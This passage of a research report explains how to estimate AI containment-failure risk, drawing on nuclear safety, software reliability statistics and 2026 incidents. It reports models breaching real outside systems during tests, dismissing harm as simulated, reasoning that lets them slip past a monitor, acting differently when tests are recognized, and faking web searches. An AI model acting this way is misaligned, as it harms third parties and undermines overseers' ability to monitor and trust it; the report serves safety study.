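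Lewis and colleagues give the example of a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which disabled several safety systems that should have been independent. Four relief valves kept working for five and a half hours, then failed because the tank that supplied compressed air to all four had run out. The WASH-1400 team treated the time of failure as random and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues observed that the same formula would give a car that had just gone 250 miles on a full tank of gas a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

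The NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still wanted its staff to use the method more widely. They could use it to compare designs and rank accident sequences, but were not to estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail unless they had adequate data.

The coding agent example shows how a ranking of fixes can be right even when the estimated total number of failures is wrong. The expected number of containment failures would be ten times lower if the agent made 10 attempts a year, and ten times higher if it made 1,000. In every case, removing the mistakes from the shared list would prevent more than 90% of the failures, while halving the monitor's other misses would prevent about 4%. The team still needs a rough idea of how often the list is wrong, because if that happened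 on only 1 attempt in 100,000, improving the monitor would prevent more failures.

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open, letting coolant escape, and operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps that the core needed. WASH-1400 covered a different make of reactor and did not include this exact sequence. But it had concluded that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk, when most safety work focused on large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this conclusion.

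The accident revived the method. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the agency's historian, reports that official inquiries then called for more risk assessment. The accident supports WASH-1400's ranking of causes, which the NRC could have acted on without trusting the study's headline number, but one accident can't confirm the study's probabilities. Checking those took until 1990, when the NRC published a new assessment based on more than 15 years of further research and operating data. According to Bartel, its results were similar to those of WASH-1400 but showed the plants to be safer.

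### A procedure for AI

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, want AI developers to make the same change. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that developers need a risk model, which here means an explicit breakdown of the ways harm could occur, with a likelihood and a severity for each. Developers mostly publish test scores instead. These scores measure what a system can do, which is only one factor in how much harm it causes.

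Murray and colleagues propose a procedure with six steps, using cyberattacks as the main example:

1. Choose scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method, such as a criminal group using ransomware against a small company.
2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of getting through each stage of the attack, and the damage if it succeeds.
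3. Estimate a baseline for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as scores on hacking tests, that provide evidence of how much an AI system would help.
5. Ask experts what each factor would become if attackers had a system with a given score.
6. Combine the answers. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range the experts consider plausible, calculates the annual damage, and repeats this many times to produce a range of outcomes.

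Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 60, the attempts per group to six and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage nearly triples to $57.6 million a year, even though none of the three factors doubles.

Murray, Barrett and their colleagues demonstrated the procedure on nine models of cyber misuse. For ransomware attacks on small companies, they found that attackers without AI failed more often at gaining extra privileges on a computer than at moving from one computer to the next. The experts' estimates implied that attackers using the best AI of late 2025 would fail more often at moving between computers. A planner can use such a result to decide which stage of an attack to defend, even if the dollar figures are far off.

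Applying the procedure to containment is harder because the AI system takes the place of the attacker. Murray and colleagues meant the procedure to also cover loss of control, but the SaferAI team is now pursuing a more qualitative approach to that risk. Carlucci and colleagues think the numerical approach fails at every stage. Cyber analysts have a standard catalog of attack techniques, but nobody has an established way to divide a loss of control into steps. No catastrophic case has ever occurred, so there is no data for calculating a base rate. Tests of how often a model tries to get past its limits are too immature to supply the number of attempts.

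These objections are weaker for minor containment failures. A company can log its coding agent's attempts to reach forbidden servers, test both safeguards, and fill in most of the small tree above from its own records. To extend the tree to an irreversible catastrophe, it would have to guess at many of the later branches.

### Failures in which nothing breaks

Carlucci and colleagues also object to using fault trees and event trees. A fault tree traces an accident to parts that failed, and an event tree needs a clear starting event. But people might lose control gradually while every part works as intended. To look for such cases, the researchers used public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI company might oversee a coding agent that can change its developer's software.

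One of their methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), begins with a map of who controls what and what feedback they receive. The analyst then works out how each control action could be unsafe. For instance, the safety team might order an agent's shutdown after it has already done damage because approval took too long, even though the monitor flagged the problem, the team made the right decision and the off switch worked. A planner can then shorten the approval process or let the monitor pause the agent.

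The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to study how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. Carlucci and colleagues used it to identify four ways in which good safeguards could wear down:

- Staff grant more exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that never catch anything, and keep the same review requirements while the volume of code grows.
- The company upgrades the model overnight, but its monitors still reflect how the old one behaved.
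- The agent's own code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and end up confirming the explanation instead of judging the code for themselves.

The first of these is a slow common-cause failure. Each change may be sensible, but they all respond to the same pressure to get work done, and they all weaken oversight. If this drift raised each safeguard's failure rate in the small tree from 1% to 3%, both would fail together nine times as often, even with no shared list.

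Trees can include much of this once somebody has thought of it. "The shutdown order arrives too late" can be a branch with a probability, and a team can revise its failure rates every month. STPA and FRAM are most useful for finding branches that a list of broken parts would miss, and for choosing what to measure so the team notices when its estimates no longer apply. For example, Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of permission exceptions and the time between an alert and an intervention.

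Neither method gives a planner the odds of a containment failure. Carlucci and colleagues also declined to rank the hazards they found, because they had no operating data and did not want to imply false precision. They have not confirmed that the patterns occur at any real company, and they acknowledge that other analysts might draw the control structure differently. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is poorly suited to analyzing an AI that deliberately evades its monitors.

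### How far to trust the total

The people who build numerical risk models for AI are fairly open about the models' weaknesses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which Murray co-wrote, reports on a workshop of 22 experts and lists what the models still lack.

Most of the models treat their factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If an attack has four stages, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds about 6% of the time when the stages are independent, but 50% of the time when the same skill decides all four. Modeling these connections takes more data than most teams have, since five factors form 10 pairs and ten factors form 45. Jackson and colleagues therefore see a case for models with fewer factors, and they warn that extra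 detail built on poor data can create a false sense of accuracy.

Most models also describe one route of attack against fixed defenses, although attackers and defenders both adapt. Researchers can't check the models against a record of AI catastrophes because there isn't one, but they can check some of the parts. For instance, they can measure how much better novice hackers do with an AI system than without it, and compare the result with experts' predictions.

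Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions. If the models disagree about the annual damage but all find that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another, a planner can reasonably choose that safeguard. The agreement is weaker evidence if every model leaves out the same factor, such as the possibility that successful attacks would attract more attackers.

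For a team deciding whether to go ahead, the most serious gap is that a risk model may leave out important scenarios. It covers only those its builders chose to include, and there is no shared framework for deciding when a set of loss-of-control scenarios is large enough. Workshop participants suggested that many current estimates are therefore lower bounds on the total risk, though this holds only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high. If a project's risk limit were 1%, a sound lower bound of 5% would be enough to stop it, but a lower bound of 0.1% would not be enough to approve it, because the missing scenarios could bring the total above the limit.

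## Estimating failure rates from tests and incidents

A team can estimate the probabilities of some branches in a risk model by running its system many times and counting the failures. A count of zero is the hardest to interpret, and a team with good safeguards will often get one.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose every run fails with the same probability p and no run affects another. Each run goes well with probability 1 − p, so n runs all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the luckier a clean record would be. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies

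(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is almost exactly exp(−np), so np is −ln(0.05), or 2.996. Rounding gives

p ≈ 3/n

This is a 95% upper bound, the highest failure probability still compatible with the data at that confidence level. Statisticians call the formula the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* A doctor who gives a new drug to 300 patients and sees no serious reactions can rule out only reaction rates above about 1 in 100.

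However long a series without failures is, a failure rate at the upper bound would produce an average of three failures in another series of the same length.

To show that the failure probability is below one in a hundred million per run, a team needs 300 million runs (3/10⁻⁸) without a failure. If one run fails, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, and the team needs 474 million runs in total. At ten hours per run, 10,000 copies of the system running in parallel would take 34 years to complete 300 million runs.

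### The limit that aircraft software reached

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. To demonstrate that it meets the aviation standard of fewer than one failure per billion flight hours, a single flight computer would have to run for about 342,000 years without failing. NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods offered no practical way to avoid such long testing.

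Having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the versions vote would get around this problem only if testers could show that the versions fail independently. If they do, and each version fails on 1 input in 10,000, at least two fail together on only about 3 inputs in 100 million. A team could test each version to the 1-in-10,000 standard with 30,000 runs without a failure. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that nobody could confirm independence at such low rates without the enormous amount of testing that the method was supposed to avoid. Knight and Leveson had already tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs in 1986, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

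Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. For an analyst who starts out considering every rate equally likely, and then sees t hours without failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

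t/(t + s)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 19,000 clean hours. Someone who claims a failure rate of one per billion hours after a few thousand hours of testing is relying almost entirely on what they believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini thought that other evidence, such as good development practice, was too loosely connected to failure rates to justify such a strong belief.

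Conservative Bayesian methods work from a partial statement of belief, because few people could honestly say how likely they consider every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from a single statement of confidence, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is below this level", and assumes the worst about everything that statement leaves open. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to autonomous cars.

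Let θ be the team's confidence, before testing, that the failure probability is negligible, and let b be the level it wants to rule out. In the worst case, the remaining 1 − θ of its belief sits just above b, where a bad system has the best chance of passing the tests. After n clean runs, the odds that the system is good are then

θ/(1 − θ) × exp(nb)

Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1. If b is one in a hundred million, a team that starts out 90% confident needs about 75 million clean runs to reach those odds, instead of 300 million. A team that starts out 50% confident needs 294 million, so its prior belief barely reduces the number of runs.

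The method is more useful to a team that has good reasons for confidence before it starts testing. Engineers can have such reasons for a simple physical barrier because they understand how it works. Justifying 90% confidence in the behavior of a large language model is much harder, since nobody can derive that behavior from the model's design.

### Anthropic's counts

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked its records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents in which a model gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's real systems. Each model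 was working on an exercise with a fictional target and had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

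To attach a margin of error to such small counts, statisticians often use the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when each is rare and independent of the others. If the expected number is m, the probability of seeing exactly k is

exp(−m) × mᵏ/k!

A 95% interval excludes values of m that are too low or too high to fit the count. For a count of three, the interval runs from 0.62, where the chance of three or more events is only 2.5%, to 8.77, where the chance of three or fewer is 2.5%. For a count of four, it runs from 1.09 to 10.24. Dividing the endpoints by the number of runs or transcripts gives the corresponding rates.

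| What the incidents are counted against | Incidents | Rate per million | 95% interval per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141,006 cybersecurity runs with possible internet access | 3 | 21 | 4.4 to 62 |
| 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 4 | 0.43 | 0.12 to 1.1 |
| 481 million transcripts of all kinds | 4 | 0.0083 | 0.0023 to 0.021 |

The highest rate, 2.1 in 100,000, is some 2,500 times the lowest, about 8 in a billion. Almost all of the difference comes from the denominator, which grew about 3,400-fold while incidents rose from three to four. About 98% of the transcripts in the wider search showed no sign of internet access, so most of them gave a model little opportunity to cause this kind of incident.

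The top row is the relevant one for a team planning more cybersecurity tests with the same arrangements. At that rate, the team would expect about two incidents in the next 100,000 runs, though the average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6. The bottom row could help forecast incidents across all of a developer's activity, but only if the mix of activity stays the same. If Anthropic doubled its cybersecurity testing and changed nothing else, the total number of transcripts would barely change, but the expected number of incidents would roughly double.

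Neither row gives the probability that a model will attack an outside system once the connection is open. To estimate that probability, the denominator should include only runs in which the connection was actually open. If it was open in 1% (an invented figure) of the 141,006 runs, the rate would be about 1 in 470.

Anthropic counted six runs as three incidents because four of the runs, all from one exercise, affected the same organization. A team estimating the probability of failure per run should use six as the numerator, which doubles the rate to 4.3 in 100,000. It can't simply add the fourth incident, because that incident came from transcripts outside the 141,006.

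The 481 million transcripts show that AI developers can produce trials on a scale that aircraft makers could not. That is well above the 300 million trials needed to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a hundred million, but the transcripts don't demonstrate such a rate because they were not independent trials of one system under the conditions that matter.

### One fault behind many incidents

All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same company, Irregular. Meta told CBS News that a misconfiguration by Irregular had also inadvertently given one of Meta's models internet access (*Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports three incidents involving Google's Gemini, which an Irregular spokesperson attributed to the same security issues.

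That makes eight incidents at three developers, all in tests supplied by one company. The Poisson intervals in the table don't allow for this common-cause failure. They treat four incidents as independent, although correcting one supplier's arrangements might have prevented them all.

Clustering also weakens the rule of three. An average failure rate of 1 in 50,000 runs can arise because every run carries that risk, or because 1 test environment in 100 has a fault and failures occur only in faulty environments, on 1 run in 500. A team that does 1,500 runs in each of 100 environments expects three failures either way. Its chance of seeing none is 5% if every run carries the same risk, but 38% if the failures cluster, mainly because all 100 environments may happen to be free of faults.

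A team worried about misconfiguration should therefore count environments and suppliers as well as runs. It may learn less from a thousand more runs in an environment it has already used heavily than from ten runs in each of a hundred new environments.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found another kind of dependence. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. That is 8.2% of runs (Poisson interval about 4 to 15%), roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's rate per run.

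The conditions were very different. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions made it appear to have no solution within the permitted scope. That error does not fully explain the behavior, because some agents did the same even with the instructions they needed. The rate also varied by model. Of the ten runs, nine were among the 43 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one was among the 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none in a combined 44 runs, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

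Even for a single model, the interval of 4 to 15% would be too narrow. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind, so a failure in one run could make failures in later runs more likely. AISI cataloged 19 unsanctioned actions but stressed that they were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity.

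### Incidents that nobody noticed

The number of known incidents rose quickly once people started looking. At the end of July, the public knew only of Anthropic's three incidents. By September 18, when Google confirmed its own, the total linked to Irregular was at least eight. Google's incidents had taken place in May and Anthropic's fourth in January, so a rate calculated in early August would have left them out.

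The affected organizations were not a reliable source of reports. The two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. AISI had no monitor designed to watch its test as it ran, and it discovered its own incident when general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. It is now auditing earlier tests for similar behavior it may have missed. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, quotes the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who was surprised by how long the developers took to detect such behavior.

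Anthropic's second search was a serious attempt to find what the first had missed, and it found all four incidents that the company already knew about. But four incidents are too few to estimate precisely how many the search misses. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence we can't rule out that the search misses half of all incidents. The searchers also knew what the four looked like, which may have made them easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

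A model's written reasoning may also make its failures harder for a monitor to detect. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have caught the Claude Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A team can double its failure count to correct for a monitor that misses half of all failures at random, but there is no such simple correction if the monitor mostly misses failures that come with a convincing justification.

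In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. The 2026 incidents support her concern about detection, although they were containment failures, not losses of control. They also suggest that published counts are better read as minimums. Sabin's and Osmonbekov's reports on Google and Meta do not include the number of runs, so those incidents add to the known failures but do not help in calculating a rate.

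### Why the rates do not carry over to loss of control

None of Anthropic's four incidents was a loss of control. Applying the rule of three to zero losses of control in 481 million transcripts would give an upper bound of about 6 in a billion per transcript. As with any clean record, that bound would still allow an average of three losses of control in the next 481 million transcripts, and even one could be a catastrophe. And if most of the models in those transcripts could not have caused an irreversible loss of control even if they had tried, most of the transcripts were not trials of that event.

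A team might instead try to estimate the share of containment failures that become irreversible and multiply it by the rate of containment failures. Four incidents are far too few for this. Even if they were independent, seeing no irreversible failures among the four is compatible with a share as high as 53%.

Data about one model also become less useful when another replaces it. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models. In later simulated tests based on those incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. If a model is in use for three months before it is replaced, its developer would have to complete more than 3 million runs a day without a failure to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a hundred million in that time.

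Test conditions change as well. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. It resumed most testing around the start of October, with real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. Its 8.2% figure applies to conditions it has deliberately abandoned. Applying any of these rates to a more capable system requires further assumptions about how risk grows with capability.

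The simulated rates of 31 to 82% are also thousands of times higher than the rate of harmful runs in Anthropic's records. Both can be correct, because the simulations measured how often a model did harm under conditions designed to provoke it, and Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in practice. If they arose in 1 run in 100,000, a model that did harm 30% of the time under those conditions would do so in 3 runs per million overall.

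### When a model recognizes a test

The rule of three assumes that test runs are like real ones. A model that can tell them apart may break that assumption by behaving well whenever it recognizes a test.

Suppose a model recognizes a fraction r of the tests and never fails those. In the rest, it behaves as it would in real use, where it fails with probability f. Only the unrecognized tests provide any information about f, so after n clean tests the upper bound is

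f ≈ 3/(n(1 − r))

If the model recognizes 99% of the tests, 300 million tests provide only as much evidence as 3 million unrecognized ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in a hundred million to one in a million. If it recognizes all of them, no number of tests is enough. The team also has to estimate r, and a model may not reliably reveal what it has recognized.

In 2026, the more visible problem was the reverse, with models doing harm while saying that nothing around them was real. In Anthropic's simulated tests, whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it treated the situation as fake in some way. These tests may overstate how often the models would do the same thing to real people, because the situations were in fact fake and the automated system running the tests was trying to provoke bad behavior.

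A model's claim that it is in a simulation may be an excuse. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Claude Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged that its actions might cause real harm, but its behavior did not change meaningfully. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, similarly found that in their own simulations the model frequently attacked even when, asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

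In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

Test recognition can therefore bias a measured rate in either direction, and a Poisson interval does not account for this bias, however many runs a team collects. The team can check for this bias by varying how realistic the tests are. If the failure rate stays about the same as the tests become harder to distinguish from real work, the team has some reason to think the rate will be similar in real work. If the rate changes fivefold, a narrow interval around any one result is misleading.

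### Whether proof can replace testing

A proof that a system will stay within its limits would avoid the need for hundreds of millions of trials. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is often cited as showing that such a proof is impossible. It builds on Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, which is that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

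The argument works by contradiction. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any program T, we can write a new program that first simulates T and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so the checker could determine whether any T stops by examining the new program. Turing showed that nothing can do this for every T, so the checker can't exist.

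The result rules out a single checker that correctly classifies every possible program, but still allows one that sometimes returns "unknown". A cautious team could run only the programs the checker approves, though it would then reject some safe ones.

It also does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe in a particular respect. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the core of an operating system follows its specification exactly. The core contains about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. This kind of software can isolate programs on the same computer from one another, so the proof is directly relevant to containment.

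The argument also assumes that the new program can do something harmful once T stops. Barriers are meant to remove that ability. If a computer has no network connection of any kind, no program on it can send a file over the internet, and we can know this without predicting what the program will compute. A person could still carry the file out on a drive, so removing the network connection is only one part of containment, but Turing's result does not apply to that part.

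The title of the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues is therefore stronger than its theorem. The theorem does not give the odds of a containment failure or imply that they are high, so a team can't use it to decide whether a particular system and its barriers have a 10% chance of failure or a one-in-a-million chance.

The most ambitious proposal to use proof is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Max Tegmark. They propose that developers combine three things:

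- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking, that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee can be a probability. For the coding agent in the earlier examples, the world model would describe the company's network, and the specification would be that no file may reach an unapproved server. The verifier might then prove that the chance of a file reaching such a server is below one in a million per run, provided the description of the network is right. A team could support that figure without running the agent 3 million times.

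This looks feasible for a small network where the company controls every connection. It is much harder for a requirement such as "the system does not harm people". Nobody knows how to state that requirement precisely, and it would need a world model that includes people. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize that building good world models and specifications is a major research problem, and they describe several levels of rigor that developers could aim for in the meantime.

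A guarantee also fails if its assumptions are false. Anthropic's tests relied on the assumption that the models had no internet access, and Anthropic reports that neither it nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration until July. A valid proof that a model without internet access can't reach an outside organization would not have prevented any of the four incidents.

A team that uses proof therefore still has to estimate how often the proof's assumptions are wrong. That can be much easier than measuring a model's behavior, because a model may act differently when it recognizes a test, whereas inspecting a test environment does not change its connections. But the estimate has the same statistical limits. If inspectors check 300 randomly chosen environments and find no open connections, the rule of three still allows for up to one in 100 environments to have one.

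## Projecting the odds to larger deployments and more capable systems

Tests measure how often a system fails at the scale tested. A developer about to release a model also wants to know how many failures to expect once millions of people use it, and how the odds of failure will change when a more capable model replaces it.

### From one run to a fleet

If each run fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in N runs is

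1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The expected number of failures is Np. For a system that fails once in a million runs, the formula gives:

| Runs | Expected failures | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a world in which more than a billion people run agents continuously. If a billion agents each did one run a day, a failure probability of one in a billion per run would mean about one failure a day.

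The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent across runs. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that makes it fail once in 100,000 runs, and a 90% chance that it never fails. The average probability of failure is still one in a million per run, so the expected number of failures in a million runs is still one. But the probability of at least one failure is only about 10%, because failures occur only if the model has the flaw, in which case it would fail about ten times.

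A planner mainly needs the expected number of failures when people can clean them up, and that number is the same in both cases. For a loss of control, the probability of at least one failure matters most, and it can be 63% or 10% at the same average rate.

### Forecasting failures that a small test misses

A team needs to know p to use the formula, but a short series of clean tests gives only a loose upper bound on it. The risk may also be concentrated in a few unusual queries. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 makes a model misbehave half the time and the others never do. A test with 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of the dangerous ones. A deployment with 100,000 queries would include about ten, and the model would misbehave about five times.

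*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict such failures. (Erik Jones, the lead author, works at Anthropic and is not the economist Charles Jones.) The method measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior on a given try. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, even though it looks safe to a tester who tries it once. Testers can therefore learn about risk even from a test in which nothing goes wrong.

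The next step uses extreme-value statistics, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in 1,000 years from a century of records. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C·n^(−c)

They estimate the constants C and c from the ten riskiest queries in the test, then use the formula to calculate Q(n) for a much larger n.

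Suppose a test finds that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, from −8 to −4, as the number of queries grew tenfold. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, 1 query in 10,000 will elicit the behavior at least 1% of the time, and 1 in 100,000 at least 10% of the time. Developers could thus use a test in which no query succeeded more than once in 10,000 tries to predict that a larger deployment would include much more dangerous queries.

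The forecast is sensitive to small differences in the test. If the figure for 1 query in 1,000 had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would fall from 10% to about 1%.

Given the elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure when a model answers each query once is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the fleet formula with a separate probability for each run. Many queries with low probabilities can produce a high total, so a model can be risky at scale even if no single query works reliably.

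### How well the forecasts held up

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were that close 86% of the time. But the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they give a developer false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of just the riskiest.

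Jones and colleagues also forecast behavior closer to a containment failure. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself to another computer, and varied its standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by about 15% on average. On questions where none of the tested instructions had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. These results are encouraging, but as the researchers acknowledge, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent with access to real systems.

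Jones and colleagues simulated deployments up to about a thousand times larger than their tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would be a millionfold increase. They expect the method to work at that scale but have not checked it. They also drew test queries and deployment queries from the same source. In practice, users find new uses for a model and attackers change their approach when one fails, so Q(n) itself can change after release.

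### What later work found

In 2026, researchers developed more efficient ways to estimate very small probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* both use importance sampling, which Jones and colleagues had suggested to reduce the computation their method requires. Researchers sample from a version of the model that fails more often, then correct for the difference between that version and the original.

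Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer to a query once in a million tries, and a deliberately unsafe version gives it once in ten. Each harmful answer from the unsafe version counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. A thousand tries with the unsafe version produce about 100 such answers, which add up to 0.001 failures, a rate of one per million tries. With the original model, a tester would need 3 million tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

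The correction works only for failures that the unsafe version also produces, so the estimate will probably be too low if the original model fails in an unusual way that the unsafe version almost never does. The team still needs to know which queries to expect, because the method gives the odds for a particular query.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. The method generates random prompts, keeps those that produce the worst responses, creates variations whose responses are at least as bad, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth of the prompts at each of three stages, and a fifth of the final set produces responses past the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000.

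In tests on 12 models, this took as few as 200 tries. The behaviors were runaway length and repetition, which waste computing power but do not breach any barrier. The estimates also varied substantially with how the researchers generated the prompts. Eshra and colleagues recommend using the results to compare models under the same conditions and warn against treating them as failure rates in real use.

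*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, tests more directly whether a developer can predict how a model will behave after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own. They then compared how often the new model misbehaved in this test with how often it misbehaved after release. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

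Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which they think engineers could fix. If the two environments had matched perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

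The simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories. However, it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is useful because developers most need a forecast when rates are about to change, although they don't know in advance which ones will.

An agent that can use tools is harder to simulate, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and records of earlier sessions. A third model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. This result is promising for containment, because an agent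 usually needs tools to get past its limits.

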